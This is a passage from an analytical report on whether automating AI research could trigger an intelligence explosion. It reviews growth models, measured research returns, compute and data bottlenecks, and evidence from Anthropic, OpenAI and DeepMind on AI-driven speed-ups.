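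Tadepalli's more serious objection is that the model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI must improve both in efficiency and in the share of research tasks it can do for progress to run away. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only the range of tasks widens, a fixed stock of computers has to do more work with no gain in efficiency.

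Ord also notes that a model of efficiency isn't really a model of intelligence, and suggests it may understate what could happen, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. His suggestion is reasonable once AI can do all of the research, as the substitution L = CA assumes. Before then, the simple model overstates progress because of Tadepalli's bottleneck.

The balance between feedback and diminishing returns also matters in broader models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links research in several sectors and lets higher economic output pay for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

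### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law model, any growth that stays faster than exponential ends in a singularity. In a paper published in August 2026, Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. He replaces kA^p with a general function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes time dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time needed to reach infinity, which is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to infinity. A singularity occurs only if f(A) stays positive from A₀ upwards and this integral is finite.

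If dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising without limit. Growth is therefore super-exponential, but A is still finite at every date. The solution is A₀^(e^t), a double exponential. Starting from 10, A would be about 520 after one year, 24 million after two and more than 10^20 after three.

Moravec found nearly the same equation in 2003 and also found that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. Ord reports that Kurzweil preferred A log A that year because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

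The expression A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number, because they benefit a little from each other's discoveries. Ord admits this is a narrow case that could easily be prevented by duplicated effort or by new ideas becoming harder to find. He would have treated it as a footnote if he had not also looked at how long each round of improvement takes.

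### The time each round takes

The equations so far assume that every tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, an AI company has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can do any research. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time.

If every generation takes the same time, there can be no singularity, because only finitely many generations fit into ten years and each adds a finite amount. If each generation adds A² to A, for example, growth is double exponential, whereas the continuous version of the same model gives a singularity. With fixed steps, double-exponential growth is therefore the normal result of strong feedback rather than a mathematical curiosity.

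Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result with a continuous model in which better software helps research only after a fixed delay. They prove that any delay, however short, prevents the singularity. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of A doubles roughly every 6.4 months. Their proof doesn't cover a system that also has an instantaneous feedback loop, but any real loop takes some time.

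Generation times could shrink, however. Ord proves that a singularity then occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in A add up to infinity.

Generation times of ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on satisfy condition 1 because they add up to one year. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit, as in Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh. Solomonoff's computers satisfy both conditions because faster machines shorten each round.

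The two conditions are independent, so meeting one by a wide margin can't make up for narrowly missing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, A never reaches a singularity, even though the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, all within about two years and one month.

In the other case, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This reaches a singularity after about 100.6 years, but one year before then A has risen by only about 461. For the first 99 years, this future would seem no more alarming than the one without a singularity.

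For the same reason, a shrinking doubling time isn't evidence of an approaching singularity. If each generation brings a bigger jump than the last, A's average doubling time can keep shrinking even though every generation still takes three months. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

### When the rounds can't get any shorter

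Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements take seconds, such as changes to the software that guides an AI agent through a task, but he expects these improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. A better training method takes months, and a replacement for today's most advanced chipmaking technology would take decades. Chan and colleagues report that training runs alone can take three months or more.

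Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related problem with the conventional model, which puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. Even a million AI researchers can't run the steps of an experiment at the same time if each step depends on the result of the last.

Suppose there is a minimum generation time and each generation improves A by the same percentage. Ord expects progress to go through these phases:

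- At first, people do the research and A grows exponentially.
- AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
- Generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
- A approaches some upper limit and levels off.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each generation is twice as capable as the last. With one generation a year, A doubles annually. If automation cuts the generation time to a month and can't cut it further, A grows 4,096-fold a year, but that annual factor stops rising. The upper limit might come from the laws of physics, or much earlier from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. If each generation added a fixed amount to A instead of doubling it, A would grow linearly once the generation time reached its minimum.

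This sequence is more believable than an unbroken run to infinity because no process has to become instantaneous. It still depends on the assumption of equal percentage gains, which is close to the proportionality thesis that Chalmers relied on. Ord acknowledges this and allows for other patterns.

A growth rate can keep rising without producing a singularity, so an observer, especially one familiar with the economic models, could easily mistake the phase when generations are getting shorter for the approach to one. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, A would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Compounded monthly, a year of such growth would still multiply A by about 310, compared with about 3 at a steady 10%.

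### Infinity on one scale only

All of this depends on what A measures. Ord finds that switching between a quantity and its logarithm, such as chess odds and Elo ratings, can change whether growth looks super-exponential. Both measures still agree on whether there is a singularity, because if one becomes infinite on some date, so does the other.

Whether progress becomes infinite can also depend on how reliability is measured. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then none. The average number of tasks between mistakes rises from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the success rate rises from 99% to 99.9% to 100%. The first measure has a singularity, but the system has only become reliable at those tasks. Ord notes that the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, is somewhat like this, so it could become infinite for a system that still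 lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

Physicists once had the same difficulty with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations gave an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. Musk and Altman have compared the technological singularity to an event horizon.

Efficiency in the standard research model may have a similar weakness. Unlimited efficiency would amount to unlimited computing power, which would solve many problems. But Ord doubts that it would make today's systems excel at everything, because much of their recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. After an efficiency singularity, AI could still be no better than people at tasks where quality is hard to judge.

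### What the equations can't settle

Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole path from today's capability to infinity, and today's high or low returns may not last. A limited stretch of data therefore can't prove that a singularity is coming or rule it out. Ord still counts high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion and low returns as some evidence against it. But near the threshold, tiny differences change the outcome, and measurements of AI capability are rough.

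The population model that Thorstad mentioned shows that a model can fit past data well and still miss a coming slowdown. Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors fitted it to two thousand years of data. Li and colleagues calculate that it predicts an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that passed last month. Population growth had begun to slow within about a decade of the forecast.

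The timing of the explosion would be uncertain even if the equation were right. Li and colleagues model improvements that arrive at random and each double capability. They set λ − β at 0.39, a value from Chan and colleagues. With every parameter known, the time left before the explosion has a 90% chance of being between about 2.1 and 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. As doublings get faster, that range narrows in months but not relative to the time remaining.

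An observer could try to distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress by timing the improvements. In this example, the model's formula implies that a single test with a 5% error rate would be possible only after about three-quarters or more of the initially expected time had passed. Real investigators could look inside companies for other evidence, but they would lack the perfect records that the model assumes.

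A finite acceleration could still be dangerous. Ord ends with a case in which AI makes everything happen ten times faster without changing the shape of progress. There would be no singularity, and no super-exponential growth unless it would have happened anyway. But each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace, so a safety rule that took three years to write would come into force only after thirty years' worth of progress.

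## Do measured research returns and bottlenecks allow an explosion?

The standard research model has one number that must be measured, r, which is the ratio λ/β. Fully automated research accelerates only if r exceeds 1. If r is 1.5, each doubling of cumulative research effort brings one and a half doublings of efficiency. Most published central estimates are somewhat above 1, but their margins of error usually include values below 1, and most of them leave out bottlenecks that could slow research.

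### Harder ideas, more researchers

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues published evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. In fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, sustaining the same rate of progress took far more research labour over time. Thorstad's argument about computer chips relies on the same pattern, which shows that β is above zero but not whether r is below 1.

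It also comes from a period when the number of researchers grew slowly. Chan and colleagues note that the US research workforce took seven decades to grow 100-fold, and they think a fully automated workforce could grow that much in months or years, even at the current pace of efficiency gains. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, though cheaper hardware accounts for some of that.

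### Estimating r from the record

To estimate r, researchers compare how many times output has doubled with how many times input has. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for three fields of AI. They measured input by counting the papers published in each field, and output by using existing estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient. If a 2025 model needs a third of the computing that a 2024 model needed to reach the same performance, software has become three times as efficient.

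Each field's output data contain only an average growth rate, with no year-by-year series, so Ho and Whitfill used Bayesian inference, which starts from assumptions about the likely values and adjusts them to fit the data. Their starting assumptions made exponential growth, where r is 1, the typical outcome.

The table also includes two other estimates. Ege Erdil and two co-authors studied computer chess in 2024. Tadepalli mainly measured the cost of running AI models, because that cost determines how many automated researchers a company can afford.

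| Field | Central r | Interval | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) | Erdil and co-authors |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) | Tadepalli |

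Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Chess has the lowest estimate and also the best output data, because the ratings of chess programs form a full series over time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws on work by Erdil and his co-authors and concludes that runaway software growth is plausible but the evidence is inconclusive.

Ho and Whitfill also measured research input using OpenAI's compute spending and number of staff. Between 2022 and 2025, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With compute weighted at two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, roughly half the estimate for language models based on paper counts.

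Tadepalli's estimate is just as sensitive to the choice of data. The most relevant measurement is how much less computing a model needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, and it implies that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year. Because this figure comes from a few models over a short period, Tadepalli combined it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowered the estimate to 2.5-fold. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so r is 1.07. The science-test figure alone would have given 1.36.

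### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculated what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply if they held after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency.

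Progress is ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. They rounded up to nine, which take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that pace, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. The next table continues their series, using the unrounded factor.

| Doublings completed | Gain in efficiency | Months elapsed | Length of next doubling | Pace compared with start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
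| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 months | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 10.6 | 2 months | 2.3 |
| 6 | 64 | 15.2 | 27 days | 5.1 |
| 9 | 512 | 17.3 | 12 days | 11.4 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 18.9 | 15 hours | 223 |

Together, the infinitely many doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. The model therefore reaches infinity less than two months after progress becomes ten times faster. Whatever the values of λ and β, if the equation ends in a singularity, the pace reaches ten times its starting value when exactly 90% of the time to infinity has passed.

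Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation breaks down in the limit, and that economists have tested such models mostly on growth of a few percent a year. The equation is therefore already becoming unreliable during the 17 months, and the first few doublings are more believable than the ninth.

A ceiling on efficiency might not limit progress until very late. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. In the table, a millionfold gain comes after 20 doublings, less than three days before the singularity. In practice, though, r would probably start to fall well before software reached the ceiling.

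The value of λ is a more immediate problem. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They hope r, the ratio of λ to β, is still about right even though the data can't determine the two separately. But the 17-month estimate depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays the same, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times faster when λ is 1, and about 44 months when λ is 0.5.

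The time assumed for the first doubling, by contrast, may be too long. Chan and colleagues start the series at today's pace, although they expect full automation to replace thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions. If that many could work together productively, the first doubling would take less than 4.5 months.

### Compute for experiments

All this assumes that extra researchers are enough. AI researchers also have to test their ideas on a roughly fixed stock of chips. How much this matters depends on how easily careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set out what follows in three cases:

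- If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing experiments better. An explosion still requires only that λ exceed β.
- If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of research counts. With Ho and Whitfill's weights that share is a third, which reduces their highest estimate of r from 1.89 to 0.63.
- If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then explode only if ideas became easier to find, in which case human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves.

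Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. Their two methods gave opposite results.

The estimate of σ based on raw compute was 2.58. A dollar bought more computing over the decade, and companies increased their use so much that compute took a growing share of their research budgets. Buyers behave like this when they can replace one input with another.

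When they counted experiments close in size to the largest training runs, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Those runs had grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as buyers do with something they can't replace.

Neither result is secure. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The raw-compute result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate prices. With another method, σ fell from above 1 to 0.89, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. The frontier-experiment result is weaker because their only figure for research compute came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much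 on it as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year. They therefore assumed that the number of frontier experiments had never changed, and they admit that this estimate could be badly wrong.

Even if compute does limit research, the ceiling could be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which σ is about 0.83 and finds that unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The number is easy to reproduce. If compute K and labour L both start at 1 and have equal weight, research effort is

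F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here ρ is −0.2, so as L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and F approaches 2⁵, or 32. If σ were 0.5, the ceiling would be only 2, and if σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing. A 30-fold speed-up would fit several years of progress into a few months. That would count as an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, but it would never become a singularity.

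Better software also lets the same chips run more experiments, so both inputs might grow together. This works if small experiments remain informative. But if a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of a frontier training run, more efficient software improves the run and the experiment equally, and the number of experiments stays the same.

Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that if a team can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand times as many experiments. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep improving their predictions from small runs, because a one-time gain wouldn't be enough. Nobody has measured whether they can do this.

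### Data and stubborn tasks

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems that surpass them. Recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied less on human examples, because models can make their own attempts and learn from those that pass a check. This method partly suits AI research, where agents get quick feedback.

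Ho and Whitfill suggest that an explosion is probably less likely if most past software progress came from better data. But they add that AI systems could produce better data themselves by filtering it and setting more varied problems. The data bottleneck therefore seems weaker for AI research than for fields such as biology.

Some research tasks may resist automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that such "weak links" restrain explosive growth across the economy. In the main US sectors studied, machines' productivity at individual tasks rose at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mostly by moving work from people to rapidly improving machines, while the tasks left to people slow overall growth.

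Davidson and colleagues find that such tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they automated all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth reached a singularity within six years. However, the result relies partly on the economic feedback loop in their model, so it doesn't show that software alone would be enough.

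Tadepalli tried to measure how fast automation is spreading. There is no public list of the AI research tasks machines can do, so Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research work has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After attributing 46% of the horizon's growth to software, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. As with r, progress can accelerate only if this return is above 1.

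In Tadepalli's model, the return to efficiency must exceed 1 as well. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases, and efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out compute for experiments. Its most surprising result is that tasks that are hard to automate may be a smaller obstacle than the cost of running AI researchers. This holds only if a task's length is a good guide to how hard it is to automate. Choosing a promising research direction, for example, might take an expert an afternoon but still be harder for a machine than a week of programming.

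### Long training runs

Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back AI research. In their series of doubling times, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, so from about the eighth month efficiency would have to double in less time than a three-month training run. If every doubling took at least three months, progress would never exceed 1.5 times its starting pace.

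The limit that Ord's generation time sets is too strict, because a single run can bring more than a doubling. Companies can also improve a finished model repeatedly, and more efficient methods shorten the training needed to reach a given level. But these workarounds would have to keep improving for the series to continue as calculated.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on technology for dividing, checking and combining their work. If this technology improves as quickly as the workforce grows, the usual calculation with r still holds. If it lags somewhat, an explosion is slower. If it lags a lot, automation could speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely, so an r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

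### Which way the errors push

Measured returns are almost certainly too high for this purpose, because computing power grew while software improved, and some software ideas pay off only on large computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would find fewer such ideas.

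Davidson gives some sense of the size of this error in an older forum post. OpenAI found that the efficiency of image recognition, measured at a fixed level of ability, doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI estimated that it doubled every nine. Applying that correction to the table's figure for computer vision would reduce r from 1.26 to about 0.71.

Measuring research input by counting papers or their authors could make the estimate of r too high or too low. A count of language-model papers, for example, leaves out the computer vision researchers who developed residual connections, a way of passing signals around parts of a network that language-model researchers later borrowed. If the omitted fields grew more slowly than the counted one, true input doubled fewer times and r should be higher, while if they grew faster, r should be lower. Ho and Whitfill think that counting only AI companies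 probably makes r too low, because academic research grew more slowly than the companies did.

Most estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while an explosion depends on how much research the trained models do. They mostly ignore later improvements, such as further training after the main run and better tools for agents, which would raise r. Gains in ability might raise it further if, as Tadepalli argues, more researchers can't make up for less talent. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, so r could be lower if research output is measured by intelligence.

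Because the central estimates are so close to 1, any one of these errors could change the answer. The confusion with compute is better documented than the errors in the other direction, so a software-driven explosion is somewhat less likely than Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest.

### Experiments and company records

The most useful experiment would test whether thought can replace compute. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress they make. This would avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, in which companies chose their own budgets while other conditions were also changing. Ho and Whitfill also want to test how well methods developed on small models work on large ones. Only a few companies could run the second test at full scale, because it takes as much compute as training a frontier model.

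Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and the same amount of time to work on it. Investigators could see how large a team can get before additional agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. Because the time is fixed, they could also separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find, which are mixed together in the historical data.

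Companies could supply much of the rest from their accounts. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. They took this idea from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two METR researchers wrote with seven other economists. METR (2026) says it studies the subject to learn whether to expect AI capabilities to accelerate.

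Tadepalli thinks the most valuable figure is how quickly models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten, and in the model, knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. None of the simulated cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Those percentages assume that compute for experiments isn't the bottleneck, so the randomised budgets should probably come first.

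## Are AI systems already speeding up AI research?

AI systems now outdo experts at some intellectual work but fail at other work that looks no harder. In 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. But when models designed new tests of AI ability for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI research needs both work that computers can check, such as proofs and programs, and work that nobody can yet check automatically, such as choosing a good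 research question.

### Code and delegated tasks

AI systems wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The company also estimates that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues cite both figures, which come from Anthropic. The second is much lower because code can count as AI-written even when an engineer planned the work, read every line and corrected the agent several times an hour.

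Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much extra research this implies. Coding is only part of research, so the increase is less than eightfold. For illustration, if code has a weight of one third in research output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^(1/3), or 2.

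Kwa concluded that coding agents give a more than twofold gain under every standard economic model, but only if a line of AI code is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025. If half the new lines were padding, the gain in the illustration would fall to about 1.6-fold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. These figures count all the time agents spend running, which can include a whole night spent on a mistake.

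Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, partly because the company had more chips. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents produced, and humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

A November update in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* series reports that between March and October, the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35% of assignments to launch one and 25% of assignments to write the code that serves finished models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026)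 reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain all of the rise.

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can still save a researcher time if its work is quick enough to check. If a researcher delegates a three-hour task and has to do it from scratch whenever the agent fails, the agent saves 83 minutes on average, minus the time spent checking. At March's success rate of 23%, the saving before checking was only 41 minutes. A researcher who needs an hour to check the result would have lost time by delegating in March but gained some by October.

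In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths predicted from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks, since it uses skilled programmers who may take up to ten times as long as someone who already knows the particular field. Even after a tenfold correction, the predicted lengths would be three or four times the actual ones. Naam's figures are a good reason to supervise agents, but they are weaker evidence about whether agents speed up research, because a failed attempt wastes very little time if a researcher can spot it quickly.

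### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Lines of code and hours of agent time measure activity, and a company could double both without improving its models any faster. To measure the pace of improvement, METR studied Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access to their models.

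METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number to put old and new models on the same scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

After considering other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the test scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

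Outsiders could not have seen all of this from public models. Anthropic finished training three of the models in the analysis between July and October and had not released them. The most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A year earlier, Field, Douglas and Krueger had interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and a fifth expected a public release.

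METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors played a large part in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR tentatively puts AI's share at 80%.

Some of the evidence for that share comes from employees' statements to METR, which are hard to interpret. Employees using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, they had estimated half that for Claude Mythos 5. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

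OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, a question that makes exaggeration harder. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If that is the most they would give up, they think 60% of the team with agents can match the whole team without them, which implies that agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. That is far below the Anthropic figure of 12, although the two surveys covered different companies. The Anthropic figure could be accurate for an individual's daily tasks but far too high for the company's progress, which also depends on experiments, chips and decisions.

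### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information from METR's report. thezvi reports that METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

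Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal. They can examine the capability index, but it mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, where models are strongest. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high. Another is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates seemed to be rising further and the index had sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

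In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and said the public report understated the acceleration of AI research.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether a company observes the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

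Naam describes the threshold as AI doubling Anthropic's pace of progress. METR's central estimates are that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its former level, just below the threshold. The uncertainty in both estimates is much larger than that gap. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the assessment and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

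### Less acceleration elsewhere

The evidence from Anthropic's two main rivals is weaker. OpenAI also keeps an internal version of the Epoch index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. It gives Epoch AI's own estimate of the trend since late 2024 as 14 points a year. OpenAI's pace is only about 17% higher, and the two periods overlap.

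Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

| Company | Comparison | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since October 2025, against its own earlier trend | 1.9 times |
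| Anthropic and others | METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI | Since August 2025, against Epoch AI's trend since late 2024 | 1.2 times |
| Google DeepMind | Its own index, as of October 2026 | No significant change |

Kavukcuoglu may have changed his mind or been speaking loosely, but his remark doesn't have to contradict the October finding. Ideas are getting harder to find, and AI could be making up for that, which would keep the index rising at its usual rate. A steady trend is compatible with AI doing a great deal of useful work, but not with an explosion already under way.

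The difference between the companies could also come from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Naam argues that this accounts for much of Anthropic's acceleration, and the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models fits that. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but not changes in staff, data or compute for experiments.

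New kinds of model can also speed up progress without doing any research themselves. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether straight or accelerating curves better predicted results not used to fit them, on four measures of AI capability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced such models in September 2024, so much of their effect should already be in the earlier period that METR used for comparison. They therefore explain the acceleration of 2025 better than Anthropic's in 2026.

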